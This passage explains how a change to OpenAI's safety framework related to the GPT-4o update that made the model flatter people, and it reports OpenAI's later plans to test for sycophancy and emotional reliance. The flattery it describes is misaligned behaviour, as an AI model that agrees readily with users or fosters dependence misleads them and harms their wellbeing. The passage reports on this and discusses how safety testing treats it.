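Nine days after OpenAI changed the framework, it began rolling out the update that made GPT-4o flatter people. The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have prevented this, because its tests measured how well a model argued for a position, not how readily it agreed with users. After the update, OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy, and in October 2025 it announced that it would also add emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, to its standard safety tests for new models. It has therefore accepted flattery and dependence as faults its own training can cause, but its policies still treat political persuasion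 mainly as something its customers might do.
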